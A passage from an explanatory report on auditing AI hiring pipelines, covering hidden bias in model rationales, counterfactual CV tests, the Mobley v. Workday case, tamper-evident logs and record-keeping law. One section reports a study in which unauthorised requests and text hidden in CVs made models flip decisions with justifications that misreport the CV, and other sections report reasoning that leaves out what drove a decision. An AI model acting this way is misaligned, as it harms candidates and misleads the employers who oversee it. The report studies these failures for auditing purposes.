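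An older experiment on GPT-3.5 illustrates the first fault. The model had to choose between a man and a woman applying for a nursing job, and it preferred the woman in 74% of trials. When the experimenters swapped the applicants' genders, it preferred the other applicant, now the woman, in 70%. Its explanations often cited skills and age, but never gender.

### Influences that the explanation leaves out

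Newer models do this too. Karvonen and Marks asked models whether to interview candidates, then changed the signals of race or gender in the same CVs (*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, 2025). In one scenario, Claude 4 Sonnet's interview rates were 10 to 11 percentage points higher for Black and female candidates. The decision flipped for 63 CVs, and the model's reasoning did not acknowledge race or gender in any of those cases. Some may have flipped by chance, but chance would not favour the same groups so consistently.

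*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated search for such influences. One language model proposes attributes that might matter, and software produces pairs of CVs that differ in one of them. The method reports an attribute if it shifts the tested model's decisions but the model's reasoning rarely cites it. The researchers tested seven models on 1,336 pairings of a CV with a job description. Five models favoured women and five favoured candidates whose CVs suggested they were Black, typically by 3 to 5 percentage points. One also favoured Spanish speakers, although the job description didn't mention languages.

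"Rarely" is a loose standard here, because the model could mention the attribute in its reasoning in up to 30% of the responses where the decision flipped. Models also differ in how often they mention an attribute. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one related to race in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, and GPT-4.1 in only 6%. As a check, the researchers secretly instructed a model to favour certain loan applicants, and the method found 85% of these planted biases.

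An average shift of 4 points can affect many people in a large applicant pool, but no candidate can tell from that average whether the attribute changed their own result. Most candidates would have got the same decision if the attribute had been different.

### Is the reasoning text more reliable?

The reasoning text usually reveals more than the final answer. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 12 reasoning models multiple-choice questions with added hints, such as the user's opinion. When a hint changed the answer, the models acknowledged the hint between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. In 2025, other researchers found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1 in a similar test.

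A keyword search found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. The search probably overcounted, because a text can mention a hint without admitting that it mattered. The results also depend on who or what classifies the texts. Young cites a comparison in which three methods gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same 10,276 cases. Still, the gap between 87.5% and 28.6% is large enough that a vendor who can get the reasoning text should store it separately from the rationale and label both.

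The length of the reasoning text doesn't show how reliable it is. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites research that examined models' internal activity and found that some had settled on an answer early but kept producing reasoning.

The reasoning text can affect the model's decision. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) had a small model, Qwen3-8B, decide whether to interview candidates for an IT job. They then restarted its reasoning from each sentence to see how that sentence changed the chance of a "yes". Sentences that described the candidate as overqualified made rejection much more likely. "Therefore, the answer is no" was followed by a rejection 99% of the time but had almost no effect of its own, because the earlier sentences had already determined the answer.

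Macar and colleagues also compared what the model wrote about the same CV under a Black woman's name and a White man's. Sentences that raised the chance of an interview tended to be more common under the Black woman's name, though the correlation was modest (0.25). They call this "nudged reasoning", in which a hidden influence changes which sentences the model writes, a little at a time.

A reviewer can't detect this bias by checking the reasoning text against the CV, because every sentence in the text may be true. The bias lies in which facts the model included. To see it, the reviewer would have to compare the text with what the model writes about the same CV under another name.

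### When somebody interferes with the evaluation

Roy and colleagues' second study tested whether a model's justification still matches the CV after somebody has tried to influence the result. It used 56 CVs for the same 14 jobs as their first study. Half the CVs had all the required qualifications, and the other half had three of those qualifications removed.

Some attempts came from staff without the necessary authority and others from text hidden in the CV. Some demanded a particular decision, such as rejecting a qualified candidate, while others asked the model to accept weaker evidence or falsely claimed that somebody had approved an exception. The researchers compared each result with an ordinary evaluation of the same CV, and counted new problems in the justification whenever the ordinary decision was the opposite of the one the attempt was meant to produce.

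| Decision after the request | Comparisons | New problems in the justification |
|---|---|---|
| Flipped as requested | 93 | 93 (100%) |
| Unchanged | 2,098 | 8 (0.4%) |

In one case, the model switched to a rejection, but its explanation supported shortlisting the candidate. In another, it changed a finding to "not met" while the evidence it cited still showed that the candidate met the requirement.

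The 100% is not very surprising. If a CV lacks three required qualifications and the model shortlists the candidate anyway, the justification has to misreport the CV, contradict the decision or rely on a waiver that nobody had the authority to grant, and each of these counts as a problem. The result still means that carefully comparing the justification with the CV and the rules should expose this kind of manipulation.

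An employer that monitors only decisions would miss the other 8 cases, in which the decision stayed the same and only the justification went wrong. Five of these cases came from MiniMax-M3 and three from DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

The 0.4% leaves out mistakes that the model also made in the ordinary evaluation, such as overlooking a missing qualification, so it is not the general error rate of model justifications. Roy and colleagues also say they checked whether the justifications were consistent with the CV and the permissions, not whether they reflected the model's internal computation. A justification could pass their check without mentioning that the candidate's name influenced the score.

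### Changing one input

The alternative is to change one input and rerun the evaluation, as with the lost page. This can test both reasons the model gave and reasons it left out.

Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, did this with quiz questions, where the "candidates" were possible answers with short profiles. When a model's stated reason for rejecting an answer was that its profile lacked some fact, such as a date of death, Rastogi added a sentence supplying the fact and asked again. As a control, Rastogi instead added an irrelevant sentence of about the same length.

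In one set of runs with three small models, 25 choices moved to the edited option only with the relevant sentence and 7 only with the irrelevant one, which suggests that the stated reason mattered. A second set of models gave 10 and 6, too few to settle the question. The strongest result came from the irrelevant sentence, which didn't supply the missing fact. With six options, that sentence attracted more choices when Rastogi added it to the option the model had singled out for rejection than to one the model hadn't mentioned (36 against 9).

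A reviewer therefore also needs a control, because if adding a sentence about SQL raises a score, an unrelated sentence in the same place might have raised it too. The file format should also stay the same. Webster cites an audit of two personality-prediction products whose results changed with the format of the CV.

It is hard to change only one thing in a CV. If the name is removed, a college or club may still carry the same information. Karvonen and Marks found that models favoured candidates affiliated with historically Black colleges even when the CVs were otherwise anonymous. So even if changing the name has no effect, race may still have played a part.

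### An audit of single decisions

*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) turns this kind of test into an audit. The software scores a person twice, once as they are and once with protected attributes such as sex, race and age group set to a favoured group's values. If the two scores fall on different sides of the cutoff, the audit flags the decision.

Barach's experiments used simple statistical models trained on two public datasets. Despite the paper's title, the experiments didn't involve a real applicant tracking system or a language model. One dataset contains US census records, with an income above $50,000 standing in for being shortlisted. The other, COMPAS, concerns criminal reoffending, and Barach used it to test the method outside hiring.

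On the census data, the edit flipped 8.0% of decisions. Only 0.9% were rejections that became acceptances, so most flips turned acceptances into rejections. Ranking decisions by how far the score moved separated flips from other decisions with an accuracy of 0.963, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Ranking them by membership in a disadvantaged group achieved 0.672.

The flip itself serves as the right answer, so the 0.963 isn't evidence that the method can recognise unlawful discrimination. An auditor who has both scores can list the flips directly, which makes the ranking largely unnecessary. Barach also reports that a flagging threshold tuned on one dataset transferred poorly to another, and recommends setting it separately for each deployment.

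The audit can find only the influences it tests for. When Barach reversed all the flagged census decisions, women's acceptance rate rose from 8% to 45% of men's. Much of the remaining gap came through education and working hours, which are correlated with sex but which the audit treats as legitimate.

Barach's audit also generates an explanation for each flagged decision, but these explanations have the same weakness as a model's rationale. In the paper's example, the edit raises a rejected person's score by about 38 points, from 28.1 to 66.3, but the explanation attributes only 21.5 points to sex, age and race. The explanation comes from a simpler model fitted to the scores, so it only approximates what the test found.

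### A worked example

Barach's models always give the same record the same score, but a test on a language model needs repeated runs.

Suppose another applicant for the backend job has an average total of 58, below the cutoff of 60. The stated rationale is that the evidence of automated testing was thin. The applicant suspects that a line about a women's software network counted against her. The reviewer makes three edited copies of the CV and runs the evaluation 25 times on each copy and 25 times on the original. The totals for each version have a standard deviation of 4 points.

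| Version | Average total | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CV | 58.0 | | |
| Clear sentence about automated testing added | 63.0 | +5.0 | +2.8 to +7.2 |
| Unrelated sentence of the same length added there instead | 58.5 | +0.5 | −1.7 to +2.7 |
| "Women's software network" changed to "regional software network" | 60.5 | +2.5 | +0.3 to +4.7 |

The margin of error for each difference is:

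1.96 × √(4²/25 + 4²/25) ≈ 2.2 points

The sentence about testing raised the total by 4.5 points more than the unrelated sentence did. That difference is about twice the margin of error, so the stated reason has some support. But the name of the network also seems to affect the total, and it is missing from the rationale. In Luo and colleagues' terms, the explanation is probably sound but incomplete.

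The evidence about the network is weaker, because the interval barely excludes zero and the reviewer made several comparisons. The reviewer should repeat that test with, say, 100 new runs of each version, which would cut the margin to about 1.1 points. With a single run of each, the margin would have been 11 points, and the measured difference could easily have had the wrong sign.

A difference of 2.5 points can matter near a cutoff. If the totals follow a bell curve, the original CV passes in about 31% of runs and the edited one in about 55%. The test can show that the line reduced the applicant's chances, but not that it caused this rejection, since the original CV sometimes passes and the edited one often fails. The reduced chances are reason enough for the employer to stop relying on the score.

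### How to use the stated reasons

A rationale is still useful because a reviewer can check its claims against the CV. In Rastogi's experiment, about 32% of the specific objections were about gaps that the profile didn't have, so this check can find many errors. The reviewer should also check that the explanation is consistent with the decision and the employer's rules. The stated reasons can help the reviewer decide what to test, but the tests should also cover influences that the model didn't mention.

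The model's stated reasons are a poor basis for telling a candidate what to change. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) gives the example of a family refused public housing because it had too many assets and owned a suitable home. Either fact was enough for a refusal, but the model's explanation named only the assets. If the family reduced its assets, it would be refused again.

Arunkumar V tested 20 models on rule-based decisions of this kind, though not on hiring. Among 17,859 explanations that gave at least one true reason in full, 37% left out something else the applicant would have had to change. The strongest models did much better, with explanations that could lead to approval in 92% to 99% of cases. A hiring rationale would have the same problem if it mentioned only SQL when SQL and automated testing were both mandatory.

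The paper recommends building explanations from the decision rules. A hiring pipeline can do this for the part that ordinary code handles. In the invented case, the software could report the total, the cutoff and the lowest SQL score that would have been enough to pass, all without a language model. The model's claim about SQL can appear next to these figures, with a link to the text the model was given.

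A vendor could instead try to make the score depend only on the reasons given. Luo and colleagues do this by deleting everything the explanation didn't cite and running the model again. In a test with planted hints, the correlation between what influenced the answers and what the explanations cited rose from 0.27 to 0.87 for one model and from 0.34 to 0.92 for another.

In hiring, this method could remove a name or a club that had affected the score without being cited, but it could also remove good evidence. If the model overlooked a paragraph about SQL in the first run, it wouldn't cite it, and the paragraph would be missing from the second run. The method also produces a new score, so it can't explain the one the candidate is contesting.

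Until someone has tested what caused the result, the employer should tell the candidate what the pipeline recorded, such as "the evaluation found no SQL experience in your CV". The candidate can correct that statement if it is wrong. An employer that says "We rejected you because you lack SQL experience" is also claiming that the candidate lacks the experience and that this caused the rejection, and the model's rationale alone doesn't prove either.

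## Who holds the records, and how can a reviewer know they are complete and unaltered?

A reviewer needs the original CV, prompt and rubric to test a suspected step or a stated reason, and different companies may hold them. Ojewale and colleagues say an audit trail should work across organisations even when each has only part of the information, because no single organisation controls a language model from training to use.

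### Who usually holds what

| Party | Usually holds | Usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | Job requirements, cutoffs, feature settings, applicants' files, recruiters' actions | Prompts and model outputs |
| Vendor | Prompt templates, model versions, traces, scoring code | Recruiters' reasons, and anything they did outside the product |
| Model provider | Time and size of each request, the model version that answered, perhaps the text for a short period | The run identifier and the hiring decision |

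Applicants' files are often stored on the vendor's servers but belong to the employer, so the vendor may not have the right to use them. Workday sells software for managing staff and hiring, and its *Transparency Report* calls the company a "processor" of its customers' content. In data protection law, a processor handles personal data on another organisation's instructions.

Suppose the candidate in the invented case complains in October, five months after the evaluation. The employer's applicant-tracking software shows a score of 53.5 and the words "below cutoff". The vendor deleted the trace after 90 days, and the model provider has no copy of the prompt. The employer can still read the two-page CV and see that zero was probably the wrong score for SQL. But nobody can tell whether the document reader lost a page or the model overlooked it, so nobody knows which other candidates to check.

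### Mobley v. Workday

Applicants may not even have a score. Derek Mobley, for example, says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's screening features, and that all of them rejected him. In 2023, he sued Workday in federal court in San Francisco, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability.

The court has not decided whether the software discriminates. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that Workday opposed class certification on 10 November 2026 and asked Judge Rita Lin to dissolve the collective of more than 15,000 people who have joined the age claim. It gives 9 March 2027 as the hearing date for both motions.

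At first, Mobley had to infer what the software did from the emails he received. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, some rejections arrived outside business hours and within an hour of his application. In July 2024 the court found that the number and timing of the rejections, together with his allegations about biased training data, made automatic rejection plausible. This let the lawsuit continue, but it couldn't show what happened to any one application.

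In May 2025 Lin allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) quotes Workday's explanation of its Candidate Skills Match tool, which compares the skills in a job posting with those in an application and reports the match as "strong", "good", "fair", "low", "pending" or "unable to score". An employer that keeps only the reported result, such as "low", can't recompute the match.

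Each employer can turn the tool on or off, so the applicants needed to know which employers had used it. They also needed to know which had used features from HiredScore, a company Workday bought in 2024. On 29 July 2025 Lin directed the parties to plan a timeline for Workday to produce a list of customers that had enabled those features. Livermore Vine's *Judge orders Workday to provide list of clients using AI features* (2025) reports that Workday might be able to leave out customers if it could "determine definitively" that they had received no scores or rankings from the features.

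A month later, in the court's *Order Re Opt-In Plan* (2025), Lin told Workday to give an outside administrator a list of employers that had used its AI features. The administrator would compare the list with the employers each applicant named. Lin said that the list would not be "controlling", so the applicants could dispute it, and that Workday would pay for a second check if the list proved incomplete.

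The list could show that an employer had used a feature, but not how the software had rated a particular person. Under Lin's plan, the parties were to get that information from Workday's customers, and the applicants would eventually have to prove that the software had not recommended them. The applicants' lawyers received a customer list on 7 October 2025, but Lin noted in the court's *Order Requiring Plaintiffs' Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (2026) that they had still not subpoenaed any third party by mid-January.

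The applicants also tried to get the data from Workday. US federal rules require a party to produce what is in its "possession, custody, or control". On 29 May 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled that Workday did not control its customers' applicant data, because it had no legal right to obtain the data on demand. Favro explains in *AI Governance* that Workday's subscription agreement allows disclosure when the law requires it, but lets customers ask a court to prevent the disclosure.

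Some companies the applicants had subpoenaed told them to get the data from Workday instead, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. Beeler encouraged the parties to work together on a solution.

Lin then sent back one question, whether Workday possessed the data simply because it was on Workday's servers. In July 2026 the court ruled that it did not. Strydom (2026), in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings*, reports that the data is stored in separate, password-protected customer accounts, and that Workday's contracts prohibit it from accessing them freely.

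Beeler's May ruling also kept Workday's bias testing from the applicants. She found that the tests had some value as evidence, but that attorney-client privilege protected them because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. The applicants argued that Workday had given up this protection by mentioning its testing in a fact sheet. Beeler disagreed, so a vendor can apparently tell customers it tests for bias and still withhold the results in court.

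Workday now argues that for most of the people who joined the age claim "there is no evidence" that its AI scored them. It adds that the applicants report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. An applicant can't tell from a rejection whether software was involved. The evidence may be missing because the software never scored these people, or because the records are with employers that haven't produced them.

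These rulings depend on Workday's contracts and on US procedure, and neither covers a vendor's own prompts or model versions. Workday's tools may not count as agents, but a vendor of agentic software could use the same contract terms.

### What the contract should secure

The May ruling depended almost entirely on contract language, according to CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026). The firm advises employers to negotiate rights to their applicant and scoring data, access to bias-test results, and a clear statement of what the vendor must do in lawsuits and regulatory inquiries.

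Vendors may get the opposite advice. Favro suggests that companies holding other organisations' data limit their right to obtain or use it, so that a court is less likely to find that they control it. This can protect both the vendor and applicants' privacy, but an employer that signs standard terms may find that nobody has agreed to retrieve the records.

| Term | What the employer should ask for |
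|---|---|
| Export | The full log of any run, with prompts, outputs and rubric, in a documented format and by a fixed deadline |
| Notice of changes | Advance notice of new models, document readers, prompt templates and scoring rules, with version numbers and dates |
| Retention | A period that covers late complaints, a stop on deletion once a dispute begins, and an export before the account closes |
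| Help with disputes | A named contact, controlled reruns on the original version, and answers to regulators' questions |
| Bias tests | Results that the employer may use as evidence |
| Model provider | The same duties, as far as the vendor can obtain them |

Deletion should stay suspended until the dispute ends. In *Mobley*, the argument over applicant data was already before Beeler in May 2025, but the court didn't settle the question of possession until July 2026. A vendor that kept deleting traces after 90 days would have destroyed the evidence long before then.

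An employer needs notice of changes because, as Strydom warns, the product it is running may not be the one it configured. It should also keep its own dated record of which features it turned on, which criteria it set and why, because the person who chose the settings may have left by the time somebody asks about them.

An employer may struggle to get useful bias tests from its vendor. Maatman and colleagues advise companies to run such tests under their lawyers' direction so that the results stay privileged. The employer could ask the vendor to run a separate test for business purposes and agree to disclose the results, or it could test its own hiring results for bias.

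Small employers often have little power to change a vendor's terms, but before a vacancy closes they can download what the product offers, such as the criterion judgments for each rejected candidate. Any employer should also try a full export before a dispute arises. If someone outside the vendor can't use the exported files to trace how one candidate's CV led to the score, the export is incomplete.

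### How a hash chain works

Even a complete export comes from a company with an interest in the result. A fingerprint, or hash, of an entry can reveal a change to it, but someone who edits the entry may be able to replace its hash too. In a hash chain, each entry's hash depends on its own content and the previous entry's hash, so a change to one entry affects every later hash.

Real logs use functions such as SHA-256, whose output is usually written as 64 letters and digits. To show the principle, this example uses a toy function that adds the number in the entry to the previous hash, multiplies the sum by 37, and keeps the last three digits. The first entry has no previous hash, so the chain starts from an agreed value, here 100.

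| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Document reader extracted 1 page | 100 | (1 + 100) × 37 = 3,737 | 737 |
| 2 | Model scored SQL at 0 | 737 | (0 + 737) × 37 = 27,269 | 269 |
| 3 | Software applied a cutoff of 60 | 269 | (60 + 269) × 37 = 12,173 | 173 |

Now suppose that somebody at the vendor wants to hide the lost page and changes "1 page" to "2 pages".

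1. A reviewer recalculates the first hash and gets (2 + 100) × 37 = 3,774, or 774. The stored hash is 737, so the entry has changed.
2. If the editor replaces 737 with 774, the first entry looks correct, but the second still gives 737 as the previous hash.
3. If the editor corrects that as well, the second entry's hash has to become 638, which changes the third entry's hash to 826.

The toy function has only 1,000 possible results, so a forger could easily find a different entry with the same hash. SHA-256 is designed to make this practically impossible.

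A chain also reveals a deletion from the middle. If somebody removes the second entry, the third refers to hash 269, which no remaining entry has. But the chain doesn't reveal a deletion from the end, because if somebody removes the third entry, the first two still fit together.

### What a hash chain cannot show

The vendor can rebuild its own chain. After the third step above, every entry is consistent, and the only sign of the edit is that the chain now ends in 826 instead of 173. An ordinary computer could recalculate even a log of 3 million entries, enough for 100,000 candidates with 30 events each, in less than a minute.

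The vendor can protect the record by giving the hashes to somebody else. If it sends the latest hash to the employer every hour, the employer will have 173 on file, and the rebuilt chain won't match it. The vendor could also use an independent timestamping service, which signs the hash with the time. A candidate may trust this more, since the employer could also have a reason to alter the record. The hash alone doesn't reveal the CV, so sharing it poses little privacy risk.

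An hourly hash leaves up to an hour in which the vendor can change entries undetected. The timestamp shows only that the entry existed by then. If a recruiter approves an exception on Friday and dates it Monday, the chain will preserve the wrong date. A full outside copy is more useful than a hash because the reviewer can see what changed, but it puts the candidates' data in a second place.

False entries are a harder problem. If the document reader extracts one page but reports two, the log is wrong from the start, and the chain only proves that nobody changed it later. The same is true if a recruiter ticks "reviewed" without opening the CV. The reviewer has to compare such entries with other evidence, such as the extracted text or the record of who opened the file.

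A chain can't reveal events that nobody logged either, but the other parties' records may. If the employer's software lists 1,000 applications for a vacancy and the vendor's log has 994 runs, six runs are missing. If each run should make 12 model calls, the 994 runs account for 11,928. If the model provider's usage record shows 12,300, the other 372 may be retries that the log missed, or evaluations that somebody ran without logging them. This check works only if each of the vendor's products has its own provider account, or at least its own label. It also can't detect a recruiter's phone call to a colleague about a candidate.

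### Full logs and data protection

A full log helps a candidate contest a score, but it also contains the personal data of many people who will never contest theirs. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to limit personal data to what is necessary for their purpose, a principle called data minimisation. It also lets people request deletion, though an organisation can refuse in some cases, such as when the law requires it to keep the data or it needs the data to defend against a legal claim.

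Privacy law can also be a reason to keep records. Strydom notes that an applicant's score is personal information under New Zealand law, so the employer must take reasonable steps to check that it is accurate before using it, and the applicant can ask to see it. An employer with no record of how the score was produced would struggle to show that it had checked.

The easiest way to protect data is to keep it out of the pipeline. If the software removes photos and home addresses before it calls the model, they won't appear in the stored prompts. The log should still contain everything the model received.

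Leaving data out can also make discrimination harder to prove. Workday says the applicants' expert in *Mobley* did not analyse age because the data from discovery did not include it. An employer that wants to test for bias could store age, sex and similar details in a separate file, where lawful, and let only the people running the test link them to scores.

If a hash chain contains the CV itself, deleting the CV breaks the link to the next entry. Keeping the CV in the separate content store solves this, because the chain then holds only a reference and a hash. The hash remains after the vendor deletes the CV, so the chain can still be verified.

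Short entries need an extra precaution. An SQL score has only 101 possible whole-number values, so anyone could hash all of them and see which one matches. The software can prevent this by adding a long random number to the content before hashing it, storing that number with the personal data, and deleting both together. Even then, the run identifier may point to the candidate through another system, so the vendor has to delete that link too.

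Backups may contain more copies of the CV. The vendor can encrypt each candidate's data with a separate key, so that destroying every copy of that key makes the data unreadable in every backup.

The log should record each deletion, with its date, the reason and the person who approved it. Otherwise a reviewer can't tell whether the vendor honoured a request or destroyed evidence. If somebody with an open complaint asks for deletion, the employer should explain that it may then be impossible to reconstruct the score. For everyone else, the vendor can delete the content once the retention period ends, and can keep the chain if it no longer identifies anyone.

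Restricting access reduces the risk in the meantime, but someone must be able to grant access when a dispute begins. Workday's separate customer accounts keep applicants' data away from people who don't need it, but they are also part of why the court found that Workday did not possess the data. A contract can keep the accounts separate and still let the employer give an outside reviewer temporary access to the records of a single run.

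## What does the law require employers and vendors to keep and to explain?

Some duties to keep and explain records apply regardless of the contract. But as of December 2026, none of the laws covered here expressly requires anyone to keep the text that a document reader extracted from a CV, which revealed the error in the invented case. California's employment regulations come closest, because their general wording is broad enough to include it. The EU's AI Act will require logs, in December 2027 at the earliest, but doesn't specify what a hiring log must contain. Most of the other laws give candidates a right to information or a human review, and leave the employer to work out which records it needs to provide them.

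### The EU AI Act

The AI Act classifies software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as "high-risk". It divides duties between the provider, normally the vendor, and the deployer, normally the employer. An employer that builds its own pipeline has both sets of duties.

| Article | Who | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Vendor | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
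| 14 | Vendor | Design it so that a person can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it |
| 19 | Vendor | Keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | Employer | Keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months, give oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it, and tell candidates about the system |
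| 86 | Employer | On request, explain the system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision |

Article 12 requires the log to cover events that help people identify risks and monitor how the system works. For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places, the article lists minimum contents, including the input data that led to a match, but it has no such list for hiring. A vendor could therefore argue that a log complies even if it shows only that the document reader ran and finished without an error.

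That entry would not have helped in the invented case, but a page count would have, even without the text. A reviewer could have compared "1 page" in the log with the two-page PDF.

Under the AI Act, the six months from the evaluation on 12 May would have ended on 12 November, so the log would still have existed when the candidate complained in October. The vendor in the example deleted its trace after 90 days. Even under the Act, a candidate who complained in December could have been too late to get the log.

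Article 18 requires the vendor to keep technical documentation for ten years after the product goes on the market. The documentation might show which document reader a given version used, but it contains nothing about individual candidates.

### The delay, and whether it covers explanations

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the start of the high-risk duties for hiring systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The reason given in its recitals is that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

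For products already on the market, the duties will apply only if their design changes significantly on or after that date. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that the relevant date is that of the first sale. The vendor can therefore keep selling the same design to new customers, and in 2029 an employer could buy a hiring product that has never had to meet Article 12. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030.

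Vendors of agentic software may not keep this exemption for long, because they change their products often. It is unclear whether replacing the language model alone would count as a significant change in design.

The Omnibus postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so the general start date in Article 113, 2 August 2026, still applies to it. On a plain reading, candidates have had the right to an explanation since then.

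An employer could still resist a request. Article 86 covers only decisions based on high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies hiring software as high-risk is in the postponed part of the Act. The exemption for older products is a more serious obstacle. It exempts operators of those products from "this Regulation", not just Chapter III, until the product changes significantly. Until 2 December 2027, every product in use counts as older, so the right might exist without yet binding anyone.

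On the other hand, the legislators could have listed Article 86 among the postponed provisions and didn't. Their reasons for the delay also barely apply to it, since an employer can explain its own decision without a technical standard. Until a court settles the question, it would be wise for employers to answer requests made under Article 86 and for candidates to cite the GDPR as well.

Article 86 applies even when a person made the final decision, provided they based it on the system's output. In the invented case, the employer would have to say something like "the system scored you 53.5 against a cutoff of 60 and found no SQL experience". The candidate could then point to page two of the CV, which would expose the error but not show whether the document reader or the model had caused it.

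Under the Omnibus, equality bodies can obtain documents through the national authority that supervises AI products. The EU's AI Office can order the companies it supervises to keep data for an investigation.

### Access and automated decisions under the GDPR

The GDPR has applied since 2018 and sets no minimum retention period. An organisation must not keep personal data longer than it needs them.

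Under Article 15, a candidate can ask for a copy of their personal data, and the employer normally has a month to reply. The extracted text, the profile and the scores are all personal data. If the candidate in the invented case had asked in June, they should have received the extracted text and could have noticed that it was missing one of their CV's two pages. By October the vendor had deleted the trace, so the employer could no longer provide a copy of the data in it.

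Article 22 restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. An employer may make them only if they are necessary for a contract, if the law authorises them, or if the candidate has explicitly consented. If the decision rests on a contract or consent, the candidate can have a person intervene, give their own view and contest the decision. Article 15 adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions.

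An automatic rejection at 53.5 would probably fall under Article 22, and a rejection that a recruiter sends after glancing at the score might too. In a 2023 case involving SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. The case was about credit, but hiring scores can work the same way.

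In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the same court held that people can ask for the procedure and principles that a company actually applied to their data. Providing a complex formula is not enough. The court suggested that telling the person how far different data would have changed the result could be enough. For example, the employer could say that a SQL score of 26 instead of 0 would have been enough to pass.

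*SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026) describes a more detailed ruling by Germany's Federal Court of Justice on 21 October 2026. The court held that if a score actually decided whether a business would deal with someone, SCHUFA must explain how it rated each type of data and how it weighed those ratings against each other. SCHUFA can't refuse just by calling its method a business secret.

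SCHUFA nevertheless won all four appeals. The cases went back to a court in Dresden, which has to check whether each score was decisive. The claimants have to rewrite two parts of their requests that were too vague. A job candidate should therefore ask for something specific, such as the score and weight for each requirement. In the invented case, a four-row table would cover most of that request.

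### The UK's rules since February 2026

The UK used to have much the same restriction as Article 22. Since 5 February 2026, employers may use automated decisions if they provide certain safeguards (Kingsley Napley, *Recruitment Rewired*, 2026). Tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health or ethnicity.

For significant decisions, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 requires the employer to give the candidate information about the decision and to let them make representations, obtain human intervention, and contest the result. The employer must also assess the risks to people's data before starting.

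These safeguards apply if no person was meaningfully involved in the decision. The UK regulator doesn't count rubber-stamping as meaningful involvement, so an employer can't avoid the safeguards by having a recruiter approve every rejection without reading it.

None of this would have preserved the extracted text, because UK law, like the GDPR, sets no minimum retention period. A person would still have found the SQL experience by opening the original PDF. But the Act doesn't say which documents they must look at, and if they had read only the candidate profile in the software, they would have repeated the mistake.

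### Federal rules and California

US federal rules require employers to keep applications and other hiring records for one year. If someone files a discrimination charge, the employer must keep the relevant records until the case ends. These rules clearly cover the original PDF, and may cover the extracted text if it counts as a record that the employer made or kept.

California's amended employment regulations, which took effect on 1 October 2025 (Holland & Hart), explicitly apply the state's discrimination law to automated hiring tools. The law firm Epstein Becker Green (2026) notes that they cover software that makes or "facilitates" a decision, so having a human reviewer doesn't exempt a pipeline.

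Employers must keep applications, selection criteria and "automated-decision system data" for four years. The last category includes data that went into or came out of the system when the employer used it. The extracted text was the output of one step and the input to the next, so it should be covered, along with the prompts and the criterion judgments. In the invented case, the employer would have had to keep the extracted text until at least May 2030.

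The record-keeping requirements still have two weaknesses. If the software never saved the text, an employer could argue that there was no record to keep. The vendor may also hold the data, so an employer that accepts a 90-day deletion period could breach the requirements.

These regulations don't give the candidate a right to see the records. California's consumer privacy law gives applicants some access, because they can ask larger businesses for the personal information they hold about them. A candidate who used both laws would have a good chance of getting the one-page text.

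From 1 January 2027, new privacy rules will apply to automated decision technology that replaces, or nearly replaces, human decision-making. Epstein Becker Green say that employers will have to provide fuller disclosures and either let people opt out or document why an exception applies. Applicants will also be able to ask about the system's logic and the outcome in their own case. Businesses must keep privacy requests and their replies for two years, but these records would preserve only what the employer told the candidate.

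### Colorado's new law

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it before it took effect. Its replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), covers technology that "materially influences" a hiring decision, including by scoring or ranking candidates. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the new law will apply to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it. Colorado published draft rules in August 2026, and xAI may ask for an injunction within 28 days of the final rules.

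The employer has duties at three points:

- Before it uses the system, it must tell candidates about it. A prominent public notice is enough.
- Within 30 days of a rejection, it must describe the decision and the system's role in plain language. It must also tell candidates how to find out the system's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of data it used.
- If a rejected candidate asks, it must explain how to correct inaccurate personal data and offer a human review, "to the extent commercially reasonable".

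The employer may withhold trade secrets, but has to tell the candidate that it is doing so.

Vendors must keep version identifiers, changelogs and notices of important updates for three years. For three years after each decision, employers must keep the records they reasonably need to show compliance. An employer can prove that it sent a notice without having the extracted text, so the law probably wouldn't have required anyone to keep that text. The changelogs could still show when the vendor installed the faulty document reader, and therefore which other candidates to check.

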